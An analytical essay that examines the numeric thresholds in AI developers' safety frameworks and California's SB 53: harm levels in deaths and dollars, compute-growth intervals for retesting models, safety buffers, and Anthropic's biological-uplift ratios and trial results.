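In each of these texts, harm can reach the threshold through either the number of people harmed or the amount of money lost. Dividing the money by the number of people gives an implied exchange rate in dollars per person. For OpenAI's 2025 wording, the table uses 2,000 to 9,000 for "thousands" and $200 billion to $900 billion for "hundreds of billions".

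| Text | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | "Many" killed or severely harmed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Cannot be calculated |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | $22 million to $450 million |
| SB 53, summer 2025 version | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
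| xAI, August 2025 | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion | $10 million |
| SB 53 as passed, and xAI, December 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, legal framework, May 2026 | More than 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |

When US agencies weigh the cost of a safety rule against the deaths it would prevent, they use a similar rate, the value of a statistical life, which is on the order of $10 million. Economists estimate it from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their own risk of dying. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

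The summer version of SB 53 matches the agencies' value of $10 million per death, and the law as passed implies twice that. OpenAI's 2025 level implies about 2 to 45 times the agencies' value. At $10 million each, 20,000 deaths would equal $200 billion, but OpenAI counts a harm as severe from a few thousand deaths. California's law and OpenAI therefore both give deaths more weight relative to money than the agencies do.

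This doesn't mean either got its figures wrong. The value of a statistical life is meant for small risks spread over many people, and is of little use for judging how bad it is for 50 people to die at once. California also counts a serious injury the same as a death, which an agency would not. OpenAI's own framework counts all economic damage, which could include lost output, while its legal framework refers to property damage and losses.

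The ratios alone also cannot show whether anyone used an exchange rate, since $10 million per person could be deliberate or could come from dividing two round numbers. The amendment to SB 53 is better evidence because it halved the number of people but not the dollar amount, which suggests that legislators were not converting deaths into dollars at a fixed rate.

Because California's two figures are alternatives, an incident that killed 40 people and destroyed $900 million of property would reach neither, even though the total harm would be $1.3 billion if each death were valued at $10 million. Yet an incident that seriously injured 51 people and damaged nothing would count. Adding deaths and damage together would avoid this odd result, but the law would then have to assign a dollar value to each death.

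The money figure matters most for cyberattacks, which can be very expensive without killing anyone. An attack that destroyed $50 billion of property would be 50 times California's level but at most a quarter of OpenAI's.

### What the figures leave open

A harm level sets a risk threshold only when it is paired with a tolerated probability. California requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material". New York's RAISE Act, as proposed, was narrower, requiring harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Suppose a model had a one in a thousand chance of contributing to an attack that killed 10,000 people. A court might well find that risk foreseeable and material, but the attack would hardly be a probable consequence. For a danger like this, the wording of the probability requirement matters more than whether the harm level is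 50 or 100 deaths.

OpenAI's own framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Under its legal framework, which goes a little further, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from loss of control and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deploys a model only if the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels". OpenAI does not say what probability is acceptable.

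The legal figures also apply to single incidents. If criminals used a model for a thousand separate frauds costing $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but no single fraud would come close to the threshold. OpenAI's 2025 definition has no such condition, so anyone applying it would have to decide whether to add together harms from many events. The phrase "materially contribute" also needs interpretation, since a model may supply only one of many steps in an attack.

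### Anthropic's decision not to use a number

Anthropic has declined to set a numeric harm level. Its July 2026 policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" for the most severe potential harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Anthropic deals with legal definitions, including California's, in separate compliance documents to keep the policy focused on the risks it considers most important. That is a reason not to adopt the legal figure, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic chose no figure of its own.

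The policy does give one comparison, for novel chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic is concerned with events whose consequences would be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. By official counts, the pandemic killed about seven million people, which is 140,000 times California's figure. Anthropic gives no such comparison for known weapons, where its threshold refers to "serious potential for catastrophic damages". That threshold covers chemical weapons, but a nerve agent could kill hundreds of people without destabilising global systems. Either Anthropic has a lower level of harm in mind here than its general definition suggests, or few chemical attacks would count.

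There are good reasons to leave a number out. Some of the harms that worry developers cannot be counted in deaths when they happen. For example, one of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI systems that could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, though the sabotage itself might kill nobody. Raman and colleagues point out that intolerable risks have no common definition or scale, and they include among these risks slower harms such as large-scale discrimination, which a casualty figure would miss. A number can also suggest a precision that the rest of the framework lacks. If a company doesn't say what probability of harm it tolerates, moving the harm level from 1,000 deaths to 2,000 may not change any of its decisions.

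But a number lets outsiders see how companies differ. Readers can compare OpenAI's level with California's, but they can't tell from Anthropic's general definition whether an attack that killed 5,000 people would be catastrophic. Like a risk limit, a harm level fixed in advance is also harder to reinterpret after an incident. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments accepted a related principle, which Raman and colleagues quote: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached."

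The case for defining catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths is stronger now that Anthropic relies on arguments instead of fixed lists of safeguards. Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, and it concedes that people may differ widely over what good risk assessment looks like. Two reviewers who disagree about whether 500 deaths are a catastrophe could read the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions. A minimum would settle that disagreement, and the policy could still describe in words sabotage and other harms that can't be counted.

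Comparing harm to a known event, as Anthropic does with COVID-19, is a possible compromise because it conveys the scale without an arbitrary cut-off. But Anthropic does not say whether "comparable" refers to deaths, economic losses or both, or whether a pandemic with a tenth as many deaths would qualify.

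## Testing again after a twofold, fourfold or sixfold growth in compute

Training can take months, and a model may cross a capability threshold between tests, so a company has to decide how often to test. In 2023 and 2024, three companies tied their tests to growth in effective compute: twofold at OpenAI, fourfold at Anthropic and sixfold at Google DeepMind. None of them explained its choice of factor. Anthropic came closest, because it published the size of its safety buffer and one reason for it.

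### How Anthropic's interval and buffer worked together

Under its 2023 policy, Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. It estimated effective compute from measures of performance, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

Anthropic gave practical reasons for testing at intervals. Developers train models in discrete sizes, testing a half-trained model takes effort, and serious tests can take a long time. The company might therefore overshoot a threshold. To guard against this, it aimed for a sixfold safety buffer in effective compute.

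With tests at every fourfold growth in compute, a model that narrowly avoided the alarm would still have a margin of about 1.5-fold at its next test. Anthropic made the buffer larger than the interval "so model training can continue safely while evaluations take place". That explains why the buffer had to exceed fourfold, but a fivefold or tenfold buffer would also have met the condition. Anthropic gave no reason for the fourfold interval, so it was set by judgement.

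Anthropic relied on the buffer in two other situations. If it later found that a deployed model was more capable than the tests had shown, it expected that the buffer would usually make withdrawing the model unnecessary. If a model set off the alarm before the protections were ready, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the test was too conservative, meaning that its buffer was more than sixfold. It could then write new tests, amend the policy and resume training.

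Nobody could measure the buffer precisely. To set a pass mark at a sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous, Anthropic would have had to know how an ability grows with effective compute, up to a level no model had reached. For its autonomy test, it chose a pass rate of 50%, called this conservative and said that it implemented the buffer. It did not show that a model passing half the tasks would need six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

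### The 1% rule

The third number in Anthropic's 2023 policy was 1%. Anthropic would treat a model as dangerous if it already had the abilities of concern, or could gain them through fine-tuning, better prompts, access to tools or other work costing less than 1% of its total training cost. Anthropic was thinking of a thief who steals a model and improves it. It noted that such a thief could almost certainly remove the model's trained refusals within that budget, so refusals could not count as evidence that a model was safe.

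This is a good reason to allow for some further work, but it doesn't explain why the figure should be 1%. The rule also scaled with training cost, which is the wrong quantity because a terrorist group's budget doesn't depend on what a developer spent. For a model that cost $50 million to train, 1% is $500,000, and for one that cost $1 billion it is $10 million. A partial defence is that larger models cost more to fine-tune, but Anthropic did not offer it.

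In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the 1% figure with a requirement to match the effort it would expect from realistic attackers. The new rule is vaguer, and an outsider can no longer check it with a simple calculation. But it is closer to a risk model, because the amount of testing now depends on who might misuse the model and what resources they could have.

### What the intervals mean in months

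Anthropic estimated in 2024 that the effective compute of the world's most capable model had grown about 35-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, the number of months a model line needs to grow by a factor k is:

12 × ln(k) / ln(35)

The estimate includes an informal figure of threefold a year for improvements made after training, such as better prompting and fine-tuning. Under its 2024 policy, Anthropic tracked those improvements by elapsed time and excluded them from effective compute. Without them, the growth rate is about 12-fold a year. The table gives both rates.

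| Growth in effective compute | Used as an interval by | Months at 35-fold a year | Months at 12-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | OpenAI, 2023 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| Fourfold | Anthropic, 2023 and 2024 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Sixfold | Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6.0 | 8.7 |

At either rate, compute would take more than three months to grow fourfold. Because Anthropic originally also required testing every three months, the fourfold rule would have made no difference in an average year.

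But compute does not grow smoothly. A developer may start a training run that ends with ten times the effective compute of its last model, and the fourfold rule would then require a test partway through. Tests during training were also the hardest to do well. Anthropic acknowledged that a half-trained model may do badly because it has not yet been fine-tuned, and that its performance may not rise in step with compute. The company planned to fine-tune models partway through training to make the tests fairer, and relied on the safety buffer to cover the remaining error.

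### A possible reason for sixfold

Anthropic's figures allow a test of whether six could have come from a calculation. What follows is inference, since the company published no such calculation. A buffer is large enough if it covers all the growth that can happen between one test and the end of the next:

buffer ≥ growth in compute between tests × gains after training between tests × growth during testing

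If improvements after training have the same effect as tripling compute each year, three months of them equal about a 1.3-fold growth in compute (the fourth root of 3). Multiplied by a fourfold growth in actual compute, this gives 5.3-fold, just inside the sixfold buffer. Six months of improvements equal about a 1.7-fold growth, which brings the total to 6.9-fold and exceeds the buffer.

A developer also has to allow for growth in compute during testing, which was the reason Anthropic gave. In 2024 it wanted to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. If compute grows 35-fold a year, it grows about 1.34-fold in a month.

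| What the buffer has to cover | Buffer needed |
|---|---|
| Fourfold compute only | 4.0 |
| Fourfold compute and 3 months of gains after training | 5.3 |
| Fourfold compute and 1 month of testing | 5.4 |
| Fourfold compute, 3 months of gains and 1 month of testing | 7.1 |
| Fourfold compute and 6 months of gains after training | 6.9 |
| Fourfold compute, 6 months of gains and 1 month of testing | 9.3 |

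A factor of six is big enough for either allowance but too small for both together. Working through all the terms would have given at least seven, and more to allow for abilities that the tests had missed. More likely, someone at Anthropic wanted a number comfortably above four and settled on six.

Some evidence supports the other view. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that higher levels of risk might call for a larger buffer "to account for pace of development of post-training or elicitation techniques", so it evidently knew that improvements after training use up the buffer. But the threefold estimate was informal and appeared a year after the buffer did. If Anthropic had assumed fivefold gains a year in 2023, three months of gains would have brought the total to 6.0 and used up the whole buffer.

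### Two, four and six: copied or worked out?

OpenAI's rule called for testing after a smaller increase in compute than Anthropic's, but it was less specific in other ways. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI said it would test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. It set no calendar interval or buffer size. A twofold interval without a buffer can give less warning than a fourfold interval with a sixfold buffer, because a model just under the dangerous level could pass it well before the next test. OpenAI also planned to forecast dangerous capabilities, because some protections take a long time to build.

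The number two also appears elsewhere in the same document. A model reached medium risk in cybersecurity if, for example, it more than doubled attackers' productivity on key tasks. OpenAI's example of fully autonomous AI research was a model that finds and validates a twofold gain in compute efficiency. OpenAI may have generally considered a doubling big enough to matter. This is a guess, but it fits the word "non-trivial" better than any calculation of risk does.

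In May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold growth in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It promised an "adequate" safety buffer but did not specify its size. The critique *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious* takes this to mean at least sixfold, since a smaller buffer could not cover the growth between tests. Including three months of fine-tuning gains at Anthropic's rate, the buffer would have to be about eightfold. The critique also points out that DeepMind did not commit to the testing interval.

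The three companies did not work in isolation. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals (now METR) for "substantial advice and collaboration" on its policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, OpenAI's framework has a similar structure to the outline that ARC Evals published in September 2023. OpenAI credited other organisations with publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged more companies to do the same. Three months before OpenAI adopted the twofold interval, Anthropic had mentioned testing at every doubling as an option for more dangerous models.

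This suggests that the companies borrowed the form of the rule and filled in the numbers themselves. Google DeepMind's rule has the same two parts as Anthropic's, including the three months for fine-tuning, but it sets the compute growth at sixfold instead of fourfold. If all three companies had made the same calculation, they should have reached the same figure, or at least explained what made their models different. Google DeepMind may have taken its six from Anthropic's buffer, but no published document confirms this.

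### The revision of October 2024

After a year of using the policy, Anthropic kept the fourfold compute interval, lengthened the time interval from three months to six and dropped the sixfold buffer. It also decided that it would first make a quick preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing, defined as having four times the effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. It would carry out a comprehensive assessment only if the model met that definition.

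Anthropic lengthened the interval between tests because frequent testing had taken time from thorough tests and from work on better methods. This is sensible if the tests are poor, because running a weak test twice as often may only repeat the same mistake. The company used six months as a proxy for the effect of improvements after training, which it had no metric for, and it did not estimate how much a model might gain in that time.

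Anthropic explained the removal of the buffer differently. It wrote that the science of testing was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". That was at least as true a year earlier, in 2023, so the explanation amounts to an admission that the sixfold figure was never based on a measurement of how far a model was from danger.

The two changes also interact, although Anthropic did not say so. With six months between tests, the buffer would have had to grow from sixfold to at least sevenfold to cover the gains after training that Anthropic itself had estimated. The company instead dropped the number and asked its staff for informal forecasts of how a model would perform by the next round of testing. If a model came out just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase.

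Unlike a fixed buffer, a forecast can take account of evidence about a particular model. But outsiders lost their only figure for how much warning Anthropic meant to give itself. Before the change, they could at least ask whether a test met the sixfold standard. The question was worth asking, because Anthropic admitted that one set of tests had not been designed for that standard.

### From compute to the calendar and the release date

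Anthropic's July 2026 policy sets no compute interval or buffer. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and must add an analysis between reports if it publicly releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those models. The policy does not define "significantly" numerically.

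At 35-fold growth a year, effective compute grows 2.4-fold in three months and 5.9-fold in six. The new schedule therefore spans roughly the same range as the old twofold, fourfold and sixfold intervals, if progress continues at the old pace. If the pace doubled, which is the change Anthropic's threshold for AI research is meant to detect, compute would grow 35-fold in six months. A fourfold trigger would then have required a test every 2.3 months instead of every 4.7. A fixed schedule gives less protection when a company most needs warning, so much depends on the two extra triggers and how readily Anthropic uses them. However, the schedule covers publication, and the company may test more often than it publishes.

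OpenAI dropped its twofold interval in April 2025 and did not mention the change in a list of twelve key changes. It now tests when it plans a deployment that might cross a threshold. Such deployments include new features such as fine-tuning, and smaller updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in ability. For a model still in training, OpenAI picks a checkpoint to test if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release.

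The same document contains a likely reason for the change. OpenAI observed that advances in reasoning could unlock new capabilities "without as much training as the previous paradigm", so it was releasing better models more often. It used this to argue for automated tests that keep up with frequent releases. This would also be a good argument against waiting for compute to double before testing again, but OpenAI did not make it.

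Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework has no sixfold interval either, though its alert thresholds follow the same logic as the buffer. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, considers it an improvement overall but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability. That criticism applies to the buffer too, since only the company can tell when the buffer has become too small.

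### Compute cut-offs in law

Lawmakers adopted compute as a trigger while the companies were abandoning it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 covers models above 10^26. Unlike the testing intervals, these cut-offs count raw operations, with no adjustment for better methods. They are also fixed, whereas a fourfold interval moves with the latest model.

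A fixed count of operations becomes less meaningful as methods improve. Anthropic's 35-fold estimate assumed that algorithms became 2.8 times as efficient each year. On that assumption, performance that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3.6 × 10^25 a year from now and 10^25 after a little over two years. The tenfold gap between the European and Californian cut-offs therefore equals about two years of algorithmic progress, not counting improvements made after training.

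Raw compute still has advantages for a legislator. Before a training run begins, a developer knows roughly how many operations it will take, and an auditor could check the count afterwards. Effective compute depends on which tests a developer uses to compare its models. In 2024 Anthropic planned to use a weighted mix of data from areas such as coding and science, but it called the method an open research question and said it might replace the metric. A law that relied on such a measure would let each company decide whether the law applied to it.

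OpenAI now has a legal framework for the models that the Californian and European laws define, and a Preparedness Framework that does not depend on those laws' compute thresholds. This division is reasonable as long as the legal cut-off only determines who has to report. The cut-off would be a poor way to decide which models to test for dangerous abilities, because a developer could improve a model considerably without using more compute.

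Relative growth in effective compute was a better trigger for retesting than a fixed amount of compute or a calendar date. It accounts for better algorithms, and it leads to more frequent tests when progress speeds up. A false alarm leads only to an extra round of testing, so the exact factor matters less than it would for a threshold that could halt a release. The weakness was that it did not capture improvements made after training, which Anthropic could track only by the calendar. A company could still use a fourfold trigger alongside a maximum time between tests, as Anthropic did until February 2026, and publish how much growth its safety buffer is meant to absorb.

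## How much help with a biological weapon counts as too much

Most developers that have a capability threshold for biology place it where a model gives "significant" or "meaningful" help to people without specialist training. Anthropic was more specific in 2025 and published two ratios. A model would add significant risk if people did at least five times as well with it as without it, and the risk would stay acceptable if they did no more than 2.8 times as well. Anthropic attributes both figures to a threat analysis but gives only the results of that analysis. When it tested Claude Opus 4 that spring, the ratio was 2.53, below the lower figure, but Anthropic still switched on its stronger protections.

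### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who can use a model with people who can't. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other group could also use a version of Claude without safeguards, so that refusals would not hide the model's capabilities. The consultancy Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric, and Anthropic compared the groups' average scores.

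Few companies did this. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and found that only Anthropic had run such a trial by July 2025. Multiple-choice tests are cheaper, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models now clearly beat human experts on most of the public ones. Those tests therefore provide little evidence about whether a novice with a model could get anything done.

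The table gives Anthropic's published results and error margins for three models. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from two earlier trials, one with outside contractors and one with Anthropic's own staff.

| Model and participants | Score without model | Score with model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, contractors | 24% ± 9% | 50% ± 21% | 26 | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic staff | 27% ± 9% | 57% ± 20% | 30 | 2.1 |
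| Claude Sonnet 4, contractors | 25% ± 13% | 42% ± 11% | 17 | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4, contractors | 25% ± 13% | 63% ± 13% | 38 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) required the company to act as though a model had reached the capability threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. A ratio of 2.8 or less would support the case that a model was far enough below the threshold for lighter protections. Anthropic did not say what it would conclude from a ratio between 2.8 and 5, but the rule would presumably have required it to add protections.

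### What Anthropic disclosed about 5 and 2.8

Anthropic introduced the ratios with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, alongside a simpler measure, the average score of the group with the model. It had registered in advance that an average of 80% would indicate dangerous capability, while one below 50% would suggest that several key steps were wrong. Anthropic then added that "further threat analysis" pointed to ratios of 5 and 2.8.

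Anthropic has described the analysis only in outline. The company estimates how often attackers would succeed at the whole process with and without an AI model, and it uses a "probabilistic model" to translate uplift in a test into uplift in the real world. Anthropic admits it is unsure how that translation works. It does not give the number of attackers it assumed, their chance of success without AI, the number of deaths an attack would cause, or the level of risk it considered acceptable.

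Under the formula for permitted uplift, a ratio of 2.8 means 1.8 extra successful attacks for every one that would have succeeded without AI, and a ratio of 5 means four extra. If Anthropic's model worked this way, the company considered it acceptable for AI to almost triple the rate of successful attacks by the people it had in mind. The added risk might be tiny or large, depending on the rate before AI.

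In the month it released Opus 4, Anthropic wrote in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that the danger "cannot be quantified in a way that is grounded in solid real-world statistics". A company that believes this can still build a rough model, but it has little reason to distinguish 2.8 from 2.5 or 3. The two ratios come closer than most numbers in the frameworks to being derived from a risk model, but outsiders cannot retrace the derivation and have to take Anthropic's word that it makes sense.

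The test also could not produce a ratio as high as the upper mark of 5. Scores could not exceed 100%, so with a control group at 25%, even perfect plans from every participant would have given a ratio of only 4. Anthropic had worked out the ratios for a "real-world" trial, which would also test laboratory skill, access to materials and persistence. It applied similar marks to the written plans and called this conservative, because writing a plan is easier than carrying it out.

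This is conservative only if the model helps less in the real world than on paper, and the real-world ratio could be higher. Suppose a model raised a novice's real chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 (invented numbers). That would be a tenfold uplift, even if the average score for written plans rose only from 25% to 63%, a ratio of about 2.5. Partial credit on a rubric makes the control group look closer to success than it is, which lowers the measured ratio.

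Anthropic also gave an alternative to the fivefold mark for Opus 4, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If this means a gain of 80 percentage points, it could not be met either, because the control group would have had to score 20% or less. If it means the earlier 80% mark for the average score, a ratio of 3.2 would have been enough. The second reading makes more sense, but Anthropic did not say which it meant.

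### How firmly the trial established 2.53

The control group scored 25% on average, so the group with the model would have needed an average of 70% to reach the 2.8 mark. The Opus 4 group scored 63%. That seven-point gap is small for groups of 8 to 10 people.

Anthropic does not say what the error margins in its trial represent. If they are standard deviations, which describe how much individual participants differed, and each group had nine people, a rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 to 3.7 for the ratio. If they are margins on the group averages, the uncertainty is larger. Either way, the trial could not show that the true ratio was below 2.8. The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4, again treating the margins as standard deviations, gives an interval of about 1.1 to 2.5, which supports Anthropic's decision to leave that model under lighter protections.

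The results also depended on the scoring rubric. Anthropic first reported a ratio of about 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the ratio fell to 1.53 after Deloitte updated its rubric. That drop of almost 0.6 is twice the distance between Opus 4's result and the 2.8 mark. Anthropic kept the marks at 5 and 2.8 even though the rubric had changed.

The Opus 4 trial also gives a reason for caution in the opposite direction, because every participant made critical mistakes that would have caused their plan to fail. Neither group produced a workable plan, so no ratio of workable plans can be calculated. The 2.53 instead measures how much closer one group came to a workable plan than the other.

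### Why Anthropic switched on ASL-3 without reaching the mark

ASL-3 is the tier of protections that Anthropic's policy required for models able to help people with basic technical training obtain or use biological weapons. It includes stronger security against theft of the model and classifiers, which are separate AI systems that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous content. Anthropic first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4.

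Anthropic had mostly made this decision before it had a result for Opus 4. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it warned of a "substantial probability" that its next model would require the stronger protections. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it decided after that release to apply them to its next frontier model even if it had not established that they were necessary. It wanted the protections working before it needed them, and it expected to improve them with practice.

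The tests of Opus 4 gave Anthropic no reason to change its mind. Anthropic called the uplift "sufficiently close" to the threshold that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Deloitte's experts, who questioned the model over three days, saw substantially increased risk in parts of the process. In a test of long virology tasks, the model scored 0.83 on one task, above the 0.8 that Anthropic had set as a sign of dangerous capability, and 0.72 on another. Some outside testers told the company that the model behaved in a qualitatively different way from any model they had tried before.

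Anthropic activated the protections without declaring that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In *Activating ASL3 protections*, it reserved the right to remove them if further testing cleared the model. This was a sensible way to handle a weak measurement. The classifiers required only moderate extra computation and would block some legitimate questions, whereas leaving a dangerous model unprotected could have contributed to a catastrophe. When one error is so much worse than the other, a company should act well before it is sure.

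It also means that the activation is poor evidence for the ratios. By treating 2.53 as too close to 2.8, Anthropic was in effect using a lower threshold, which it never specified. It had described Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 2.1 as below the threshold without raising that concern.

Nine months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) still left the question open. The company wrote that its models under ASL-3 "potentially do meet" the threshold and that it was highly uncertain for three reasons: it doesn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and it can test only stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

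The report, published in February, lists 2.8 as the "ASL-3 threshold" and does not mention 5 beside it. In May 2025, 2.8 was the highest ratio at which risk was still considered acceptable. The report gives the number a firmer meaning, and the table where it appears does not explain the change.

Anthropic had also stopped running this trial on its best models. It did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, so the table shows Opus 4's result instead. If cheaper automated tests show that a model is at least as capable as Opus 4, it now gets ASL-3 protections automatically. Anthropic reserves uplift trials for weaker models, and uses the ratio to decide whether they can have weaker protections.

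### How the baseline moves the ratio

A ratio depends on the control group's score as much as on the model. The table below keeps the gain at 38 points, as in the Opus 4 trial, and changes only the control group's score. The top and bottom rows are invented.

| Control group | Score without model | Score with model | Gain in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less able or worse equipped | 15% | 53% | 38 | 3.5 |
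| As in the Opus 4 trial | 25% | 63% | 38 | 2.5 |
| More able or better equipped | 40% | 78% | 38 | 2.0 |

The model adds the same amount in each row, but the ratio is well above 2.8 in one and well below it in another. The row with the lowest ratio has the best plans. If danger depends on how good the final plan is, the ratio ranks the three cases in reverse order of danger.

Anthropic's 2025 policy defined the baseline by three conditions. The comparison was with online resources as they stood in 2023. Attackers would have funding and up to one year. They would have a basic background in science or engineering but no specialised expertise. Anthropic conceded in a footnote that this comparison is "hard to make in practice", and the trial did depart from it:

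- Anthropic does not describe any attempt to limit the control group to material from 2023. If the internet had become more useful by 2025, the control group did better than the policy's baseline and the measured ratio was too low.
- Participants had two days, not a year. More time would help both groups. It would probably help the control group more if the model mainly saves people the work of finding and checking information, and it would help the other group more if the model mainly gets them past problems that no amount of searching solves.
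- The contractors came from two firms, Sepal AI and Mercor, and the account of the trial doesn't give their education. Graduates in biology would be a stronger control group than graduates in engineering.

It is also not quite clear what the control group could use. The system card refers to basic internet resources, while the 2026 Risk Report describes people who could use the internet but not Anthropic's models. The report's wording would allow another company's chatbot, and using one would raise the control score and make Claude look less helpful.

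Fixing the baseline in 2023 keeps the control group's score from rising with each new generation of freely available AI tools. If that score rose from 25% to 50% while the score with the model rose from 63% to 90%, the ratio would fall from 2.5 to 1.8, even though people with the model were now producing far better plans. The *Issue Brief* (2025) on biosafety from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, calls this problem the "shifting goalpost".

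But the Forum also thinks a fixed year may become too inflexible, and it leaves the choice of baseline open. A 2023 baseline measures how much more dangerous the world has become since then, not the risk that one more model adds when similar ones are already available.

### What other developers mean by significant help

By May 2025, the Forum's members had mostly settled on the same kind of threshold. A model crosses it when, compared with other available resources, it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat. The table shows how five of them worded it then.

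| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly assist" | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" assistance that enables them to create a known threat | Tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | A "low-resourced actor" | A "substantial increase" in ability to cause a mass casualty event | Not stated |
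| Amazon | Non-experts | "Material uplift" that lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon | Other public research and tools |
| Microsoft ("High" level) | People with medium skill, such as a science degree | "Meaningful uplift" in developing and delivering a known threat | Not stated |

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so outsiders cannot easily compare the developers' results. It suggests that the industry agree on a definition but does not propose a figure. The brief does not include the figures of 5 and 2.8 that Anthropic had already published with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

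The thresholds also measure different things, so a shared figure would not reconcile them. Anthropic's concerns how much a model helps, so a ratio suits it. OpenAI's and Amazon's concern whether a novice can do the job with that help. If a model raised people's scores on a rubric from 4% to 20%, they would have improved fivefold but still be nowhere near a working plan. Anthropic would have reason for alarm, but OpenAI might not. The right measure for OpenAI's wording is an absolute level of performance, with the comparison to 2021 used to show that the model was the cause.

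Google DeepMind's version adds a requirement that the model increase someone's ability to kill many people, which excludes help with agents that could harm only a few. But it includes no baseline for measuring the increase, so the increase can't be expressed as a number.

Even Anthropic's wording varied. The summary table in its 2025 policy referred to help to "create/obtain and deploy" weapons, while the detailed definition in the appendix said "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Under the second wording, a model that helped with only one of these stages could meet the threshold. The 2026 policy uses the first wording.

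Chemical weapons fall under the same threshold at several companies, but Anthropic's ratios apply to biology only. In 2025, Anthropic ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on analysis by British and American government institutes. It later explained that causing a catastrophe with chemical weapons would probably take many smaller attacks, which would give the authorities more chances to notice. By 2026 it had removed radiological and nuclear weapons from this part of its analysis, because lack of materials is a bigger obstacle to building them than lack of knowledge.

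### What later trials add

Whether 2.8 was a good threshold depends on how gains on written tasks carry over to laboratory work. The early evidence is limited. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people carried out basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and the Claude group did no better.

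Uplift was low because everyone did surprisingly well, including the participants who had only the internet. Many experts had argued that novices would fail because laboratory work takes practical skill that nobody can learn from a text. If people with an internet connection can manage the basic steps, that barrier is weaker than the experts thought, so the low uplift is not good news about the overall risk. The pilot had only eight participants and easy tasks, so its results were inconclusive. In September 2025 Anthropic was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study through the Frontier Model Forum with the non-profit Sentinel Bio.

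The trend is clearer in trials that test written plans. A similar experiment in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that people wrote with language models and plans they wrote with the internet alone. Anthropic's trials two years later found large differences. This supports the company's decision to treat uplift as a current concern, but it doesn't show the ratio at which concern should start.

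For more advanced threats, Anthropic has moved away from ratios. It asks people with doctoral-level expertise to work out a protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, then counts the critical failures in their protocols. An average of at least 1.8 failures rules out the higher level of capability. In February 2026, Anthropic reported an average of 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.6. It did not explain in that report why it chose 1.8.

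Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, narrowed the gap. *Section 2*, part of an online summary of its system card, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures with the model in a virology trial, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6. The control group scored 0.27 on average and people who used Mythos Preview as an agent scored 0.68, a ratio of 2.5. Opus 4 had the same ratio a year earlier, in a different trial that sounded easier. The February report gave 5.6 critical failures for Opus 4.6 rather than 6.6, so results from separate rounds may not be directly comparable.

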